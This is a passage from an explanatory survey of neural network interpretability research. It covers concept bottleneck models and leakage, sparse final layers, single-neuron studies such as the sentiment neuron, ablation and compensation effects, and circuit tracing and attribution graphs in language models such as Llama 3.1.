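### Networks with labelled concepts before the output

Researchers can also design a network whose last steps are easier to read, rather than explain an existing one. A classifier with a single score, such as a spam filter that blocks anything above 0, automatically satisfies the screening condition because its single unit is the output. The same is true of a reward model, a network that rates the quality of a language model's answer with one number, usually for training. But the single unit has the same limits as the yes-or-no loan decision. A reward of 2.3, for example,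 could reflect an answer's accuracy, length or flattering tone.

Concept bottleneck models aim to record the reasons too. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks in which one layer has a unit for each of a list of human concepts. The final prediction can use only those units:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here *x* is the input, $\hat{c}$ contains the predicted concepts and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. The input affects the prediction only through the concept layer as a whole, and each unit in that layer has a label. In one task, the network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. In another, it identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

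The researchers trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of an already trained *g*. In joint training, both parts learn together.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
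| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays and reduced it by a few percentage points on birds. A doctor could also correct a concept, for example by marking an apparent bone spur as a flaw in the image, and see how the grade changed. Accuracy improved considerably when the researchers simulated such corrections.

All this depends on each unit containing only the information its label describes. A unit for "low income" might have the value 0.91 for applicants from one neighbourhood and 0.89 for applicants from another. A person would read both as "yes", but the next layer could respond differently to the two values. Researchers call this leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) gave an early warning, reporting that the parts of an image that influenced a concept unit didn't correspond to anything meaningful.

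Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained two concept units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which is useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two units' values identified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The units' values were continuous, and the degree to which a digit differed from a 4, for example, revealed a lot about its shape.

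The second network was trained after the concept units were finished, so joint training didn't cause the leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists training the two parts separately among the proposed remedies for leakage, along with restricting each concept to yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts can leak if there are enough of them.

Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer depended equally on three independent concepts, but the network had units for only two. A classifier given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third concept. Someone who read only the units' labels would therefore misunderstand how the network made its decisions.

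Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty to make each unit's value predictable from its concept alone. If the penalty worked perfectly, two applicants with the same true value for "low income" would have the same distribution of values in that unit.

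Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores for leakage. The first measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does, and the second measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true concepts do. They report that these scores are good predictors of what happens when people correct concepts.

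A low score can still be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the first measure to four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two richer versions scored 0.098 and 0.108, and an energy-based version scored 0.002. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept units are clean but don't produce the decision.

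### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. Leakage can be benign if people can still improve predictions by correcting the concepts. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to perform well after someone has corrected all its concepts.

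That standard is reasonable for a useful tool but too weak for a summary of the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the prediction, and points out that this is equally true of models without leakage.

Correcting only some of a network's errors can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. Suppose a network approves a loan if its flag for good income minus its flag for high debt is above 0, where each flag is 0 or 1. An applicant has both good income and high debt, so the right score is 0 and the network should refuse. If the network misses both, the score is still 0 and it refuses. If a loan officer then corrects only the income flag, the score rises to 1 and the network wrongly approves the loan.

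Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied this risk in models that have concept units and an extra channel for other information. They proved that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when the model almost exactly meets two proposed conditions for benign leakage: the extra channel contains whatever the concepts leave out, and information about each concept stays in its own unit. In experiments, harm was more common when the list of concepts was less complete. Training for the case where someone corrects every concept didn't reliably prevent harm when they corrected only a few, as a busy person would. Adding a penalty for any correction that made the prediction worse substantially reduced the harm.

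### Sparse last layers

A less demanding approach keeps the network's own features and limits how many of them each decision can use. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced only the last layer of trained networks. Training penalised the new layer's weights, so most of them became zero. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 could classify well with about 20 features per class instead of 2,048.

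They then tested how much of each model's accuracy came from the features with the largest weights, using ten per class for images and five for text. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Ordinary layer | Top features only | Without them | Sparse layer | Top features only | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
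| Positive or negative text | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

In the ordinary text classifier, the five most heavily weighted features were almost useless by themselves, and the model barely depended on them, so listing them as the reasons for a decision would have been seriously misleading. In the sparse version, five features accounted for the whole decision. These results show that an ordinary last layer is far from depending on one unit, but that training can reduce the number to a handful with a modest loss in performance.

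A short list makes bad reasons easier to find. Wong and colleagues examined a toxic-comment classifier that other researchers had retrained because it treated mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the retrained model now treated these mentions as evidence against toxicity, which the toxicity score alone would not have revealed. Adding the word "christianity" to an insult lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed the verdict to "not toxic". The effect on each score was small, and the insults in their examples had scored only just above the cutoff.

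The sparse layer explains the modified network, which may not make decisions on the same basis as the original. Its features also need their own explanations, which have the usual problems. Wong and colleagues tested how well people could use the features. They showed participants pictures of five features for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would match to that class most strongly. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one; guessing would give 33%. The five features were chosen at random from those each layer used, so people might have done better with the full list.

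## How much of a decision can one neuron carry in practice?

One neuron can encode nearly everything a network has learned about a simple property, such as whether a review is positive, and adjusting one neuron's activation can change the kind of answer a language model gives. But even simple decisions usually depend on dozens or hundreds of neurons, and the neurons that correlate most strongly with a decision do not always cause it.

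### The sentiment neuron

The best-known candidate for a neuron that summarises a whole judgement comes from a model trained on Amazon product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million reviews, without labels showing which ones were positive. It was a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one step at a time and updates the same units at each step. It had a single layer of 4,096 units, so all of them were close to the output.

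The researchers then ran the network over film reviews from IMDB and trained a simple classifier on the units' values at the end of each review. The classifier classified 92.88% of the reviews correctly using all 4,096 units, and a cutoff on the value of just one unit classified 92.30% correctly. That unit's values formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

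The unit also influenced what the network wrote. When the researchers held it at 1, the network generated praise, such as "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, it generated complaints, although some still included a positive sentence.

So this neuron both records sentiment and affects the output. But the network's decision is always the next byte, and sentiment is only one influence on it. A value of −1 makes a complaint more likely, while the other 4,095 units help determine whether the complaint is about a crib or a pair of trousers.

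Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the classifier needs this neuron. They retrained it with and without the sentiment neuron on four collections of reviews, with these percentages correct:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
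| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron made very little difference, and on the Treebank accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

Donnelly and Roegiest's results show that the other neurons also contain most of the network's information about sentiment, although Radford and colleagues had suggested that almost all of it was in this one. The neuron is therefore nearly sufficient for judging sentiment but not necessary. However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so their results don't show how the model would write without it.

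They also found that the units' final values depend heavily on the last few words. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank review, the accuracy of the classifier with all the units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, barely better than guessing. Averaging each unit's value over the whole review kept accuracy at 89.1%. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one extra word but not with ten. This test covered all the units together, but the sentiment neuron probably has the same weakness, since Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment.

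Later language models seem to spread sentiment over more neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single direction captures most of it across a range of models, and that changing activity along this direction affects their output. In GPT-2 Small, several neurons contribute to the direction in different contexts. According to the paper's appendix, one seems to respond to "however" after something negative, and another to negative words after a contraction of "not". The direction could summarise sentiment, but each of these neurons contributes only one piece of evidence for it.

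### Removing the units that matter most to one class

Researchers can test how many units an image classifier needs for a decision by removing units from the network. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They studied the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, which is followed by two more hidden layers.

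For each class, they set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much this reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all the others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this test. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, a loss of more than half the network's advantage over guessing.

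They then removed larger groups, without retraining the network:

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy in choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

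About 4% of the layer's units account for most of a class decision, so explanations can be short. The results give less support to the idea that a single neuron can summarise the decision. The snow detector doesn't represent "ski resort", and the network still has to combine it with the detectors for mountains, houses and trees. The units that best matched a human concept were also important to many different classes, so knowing that one of them is active leaves several decisions possible.

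### Are selective neurons more important?

A neuron that responds to only one class seems the most promising candidate for a summary of that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more to a network's performance. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

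where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only for dogs scores 1.

They then measured each unit's importance by setting it to zero and recording the change in the network's loss. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with importance. In an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity rose with depth, so later units looked more like summaries of a class, but the most selective of them were no more important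 than other units in the same layers.

This can be consistent with the ski resort results, because Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect on one class, while Morcos and colleagues measured the effect on all classes together. If every scene class has the same number of test images, misclassifying every "ski resort" image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, so a unit can be crucial to one decision and still barely affect overall accuracy.

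Removing units one at a time can also miss useful units whose role others can fill. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that another study, which removed many units together, found selective units beneficial. It adds that removing units can test whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need class-selective units, and that in some cases learning them made performance worse.

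Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depend more on single units tend to generalise less well. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and these lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels when the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. A network whose decisions rested on one neuron might therefore have learned its task badly.

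These results concern neurons that respond to particular classes. Morcos and colleagues did not test neurons that respond to features such as snow, so such neurons could still be important.

### Tracking a decision without causing it

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations, written by GPT-4, had scored at least 0.8. They first checked when the neurons fired. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50% of the phrases on which the neuron fired. One neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week" failed to fire on a mention of Thursday.

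They then tested whether neurons affect the output as their explanations imply. Suppose some neurons are said to represent years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers can run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record those neurons' activations, and insert them into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neurons do represent the year, the model should now answer "2001".

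Huang and colleagues ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places. In most tasks, though not for numbers, the neurons with the best explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words worked much better, but still took hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

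An explanation can fail this test and still be right, because a neuron that responds to numbers may have a function that the task doesn't require.

#### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can also understate a component's role, because later layers may make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

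They distinguished two effects of a layer on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer adds to that logit through the residual stream, with everything else unchanged. The total effect also includes how later layers respond. When the researchers removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of its direct effect on average. At that rate, removing a layer that added 2.0 to the logit of "baseball" would lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

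Sometimes a later attention layer compensated by contributing more than usual. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

So a component with a small total effect may still do a lot in the intact model, because other components can compensate when it is removed. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so the 70% figure may not apply to single neurons. The problem also shrinks towards the output, because fewer layers are left to compensate. A neuron in the last MLP block has only the final rescaling after it, so its ablation results are easier to interpret than those of a neuron in a middle layer.

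#### A similar problem in the brain

Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the brain's parietal cortex. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP in macaques as they judged which way a pattern was moving. The neurons' activity built up as if they were accumulating evidence, and its fluctuations correlated strongly with the animals' choices. By the usual standards, "evidence for this choice" would be an excellent explanation of such a neuron.

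Yet temporarily silencing LIP had no measurable effect on the monkeys' choices. Silencing the middle temporal area, which represents motion, seriously impaired those choices, although activity there correlated only weakly with them.

*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, a 2022 paper, complicates the conclusion that LIP plays no part. Two of its four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. If the rest of the brain can compensate for the loss of LIP, an experiment might find no deficit even though LIP normally contributes to the decision. The study by Katz and colleagues therefore shows only that monkeys can make these choices without LIP, not that LIP never influences them.

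### Tracing one answer through a language model

Researchers can start with an answer and work backwards to the neurons that produced it, instead of starting with a neuron that has a good explanation. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with its capital.

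They began by replacing each nonlinear step in the model with a linear one that gives the same result on this particular input. This makes it easy to estimate how much each neuron contributes:

$$\text{attribution}_v = a_v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_v$ is the neuron's activation and *m* is the sum of the model's five highest logits. If a neuron's activation is 2 and each extra unit of activation would raise *m* by 0.3, its attribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

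The researchers kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, apart from 12 that were active on every task. That left 257 neurons. From these, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The layers run from 0 to 31:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
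| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | States in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups roughly follow the order of the reasoning, from Dallas in the earliest layers to Austin in the last two, although several overlap in depth. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found the same six kinds of component in a different model with a different method, so the overall result doesn't depend on one method.

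The neurons nearest the output have the least informative explanations. The neuron for words ending in "un" is in layer 30, the second-to-last layer. "Austin" doesn't end in "un", and someone who read only that description would learn nothing about Dallas, Texas or capitals. The neuron might still be important for producing the answer, like the next-token neurons that promote one word for several different reasons.

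To check the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one group at a time by numbers between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one of these numbers changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' labels. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

This is much better evidence than descriptions alone, but it has limits. The researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, and a neuron at four times its usual activation may behave in ways it never would on ordinary text. They also chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 neurons passed the same attribution threshold, so an explanation based on only 9% of the neurons may leave out something important.

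#### One neuron that changes most answers

Arora and colleagues then tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions about different cities. Its negative activations are the relevant ones here, and its automatically generated description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question.

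Steering this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. For the Dallas question, the top answer would change from "Austin" to "Texas".

This result may differ from Huang and colleagues' finding that no single neuron could change the model's behaviour because the two studies chose and tested neurons differently. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by explanation score, while Arora and colleagues picked the neuron in its group with the highest estimated effect on the answer. For their test, Huang and colleagues inserted a neuron's value from one question into another and checked whether the model gave the right answer to the first. Arora and colleagues' test, turning a capital into a state, is easier because the neuron only has to control which step of the reasoning the model outputs. The models were different too, so we can't tell how much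 each difference matters.

Even this neuron carries only part of the decision. It affects whether the model names a capital, but other neurons have to supply the information that the state is Texas, so it doesn't screen off the rest of the network. It has the clearest effect on the reasoning of any single neuron in this example, yet it is about three-quarters of the way through the model, with eight more layers after it. The neurons at the end mostly deal with the word itself.

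#### Splitting an answer into parts

In addition problems, different neurons can track different properties of the answer. Arora and colleagues gave the same model 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on some property of the sum. One neuron in layer 21 tracked the last digit, another in the same layer tracked whether the sum was odd or even, and one in layer 28 tracked the tens digit. For each possible last digit, they found a neuron whose attribution separated sums ending in that digit from other sums with an AUC of at least 0.9 (or at most 0.1, which is equally informative in reverse).

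If the answer is 73, a neuron can accurately represent the 3 without representing the 7. These results don't rule out a neuron that represents the whole sum, but the model can evidently produce the sum without one.

### How many neurons does a simple decision need?

Choosing between "has" and "have" is among the simplest decisions a language model makes. To complete "The secretaries near the cars", the model must identify "secretaries" as the subject and choose a plural verb. Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons this takes in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

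They tested each candidate circuit by keeping its neurons active and fixing all the other MLP neurons at their average activations. The score, called faithfulness, is the share of the model's normal behaviour that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Each *m* is the average of the correct verb form's logit minus the wrong form's. The full model gives $m_{\text{full}}$, the circuit gives $m_{\text{circuit}}$, and fixing every neuron at its average gives $m_{\text{none}}$. Faithfulness is 1 when $m_{\text{circuit}}$ equals $m_{\text{full}}$. If the three values are 5, 4.6 and 1, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9.

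A circuit could score well and still leave out backup neurons that do the same job. The researchers therefore also fixed the circuit's neurons at their averages and let the others run. They used the same formula to score the result and called this score completeness, though its ideal value is 0.

About 200 neurons, a tiny fraction of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over four types of sentence. That is still about 200 times as many as would be needed if one neuron summarised the whole decision, even though the decision was only between two forms of a verb.

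Two features of the measure make the circuit look more self-contained than it is. The model's attention layers keep running normally, so the 200 neurons don't account for how the model finds the right noun. Faithfulness also compares averages, so a circuit can get a perfect score while behaving differently from the model on individual sentences. For example, if the full model's lead is 5 on each of two sentences and the circuit's lead is 9 on one and 1 on the other, both average 5.

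In a larger circuit of 500 neurons, the neurons' roles vary with depth. At the subject noun, the circuit mostly uses middle-layer neurons that respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the circuit uses very late neurons that help determine the verb's form. One in layer 29 fires before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch.

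The automatic descriptions of these neurons often missed their connection to grammar. One neuron in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English, but its description for negative activations mentions only direct references to objects or concepts. Its description for positive activations mentions the token "podem", a Portuguese verb form meaning "they can". Arora and colleagues had to read the examples that activated the neurons most strongly to find the connection.

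### Summarising many neurons at once

If no single neuron can capture a whole decision, a readable summary of the neurons that matter to it might be the best alternative. Researchers have tried drawing graphs of these neurons, grouping them automatically and translating a layer's activity into text.

#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the important units behind one answer and how much each affects the others. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to questions such as the one about Dallas. Both groups use the features of a cross-layer transcoder as units. This is a transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers. Arora and colleagues draw similar graphs with ordinary neurons.

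In their version, the strength of a connection from neuron *s* to neuron *t* is the share of *t*'s activation that comes from *s*, multiplied by *t*'s attribution. If a Texas neuron supplies a quarter of the activation of a "say a capital" neuron, and the "say a capital" neuron has an attribution of 0.6, the connection has a strength of 0.15. A reader can follow the strongest connections back from the answer to the words in the question.

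Such a graph keeps the steps that a last-layer neuron loses, but it leaves out several things:

- The method treats the model's attention pattern as fixed. The graph can show that information came from the word "Dallas", but not why the model attended to that word.
- A transcoder reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, so a graph based on one needs extra "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself.
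- Small contributions disappear. If 1,000 neurons each contributed 0.1% of the total, they would account for all of it, but none would pass the 0.5% threshold.
- The Dallas graph explains the sum of the five highest logits. If "Austin" and "Dallas" are both among the five, a neuron that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount has an attribution of 0, even though it may decide which of them wins.

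The last problem is easy to avoid when there are two clear alternatives. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues traced the difference between two logits, so the attributions concern the choice itself.

Researchers can check a graph by steering its units, as in the Dallas example, or by measuring its faithfulness. When Arora and colleagues tested the connections as well as the neurons in the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of more than 80%. A graph that a person can read therefore shows only a small part of the graph needed to reproduce the decision.

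#### Automatic descriptions of groups

Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They say their follow-up system, ADAG ("automatically describing attribution graphs"), goes a long way towards solving this. It automatically groups related neurons and describes them, which they did by hand for Dallas.

Any such grouping hides differences between the grouped neurons. In the hand-made version, the label "Dallas" covers one neuron whose description is mainly about Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. The label makes sense for this question, but neither neuron is specific to Dallas, and the same two might need a different label on a question about Houston.

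A good check would be to predict the effect of steering a group from its description alone, on questions that weren't used to write the description. Shuffling the descriptions between groups would also help. If the shuffled descriptions predicted the results equally well, the descriptions would be too vague to explain the decision.

#### Turning activity into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe a model's activity without first dividing it into neurons or groups. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system converts the activity into another form and then tries to rebuild the original, but its intermediate form is ordinary text. One part writes the text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone.

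This tests the summary, because a description that omits too much will produce a poor reconstruction. Gauderis and colleagues set a similar standard, that explanations should be detailed enough to reconstruct what they describe.

But a good reconstruction wouldn't guarantee a good explanation. Because the two parts learn together, they could come to use a word in a way that a human reader would misunderstand. The reconstruction could also be close overall but miss a small component that determines whether the model answers "Austin" or "Dallas". Researchers can test for that by putting the reconstructed activity back into the model and checking whether the answer stays the same. They can also change one statement in the text, for example from Texas to California, and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

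Even a description that passed both tests would cover only one point in the model's computation, so a description of a late layer might mention Austin but leave out Dallas and Texas.
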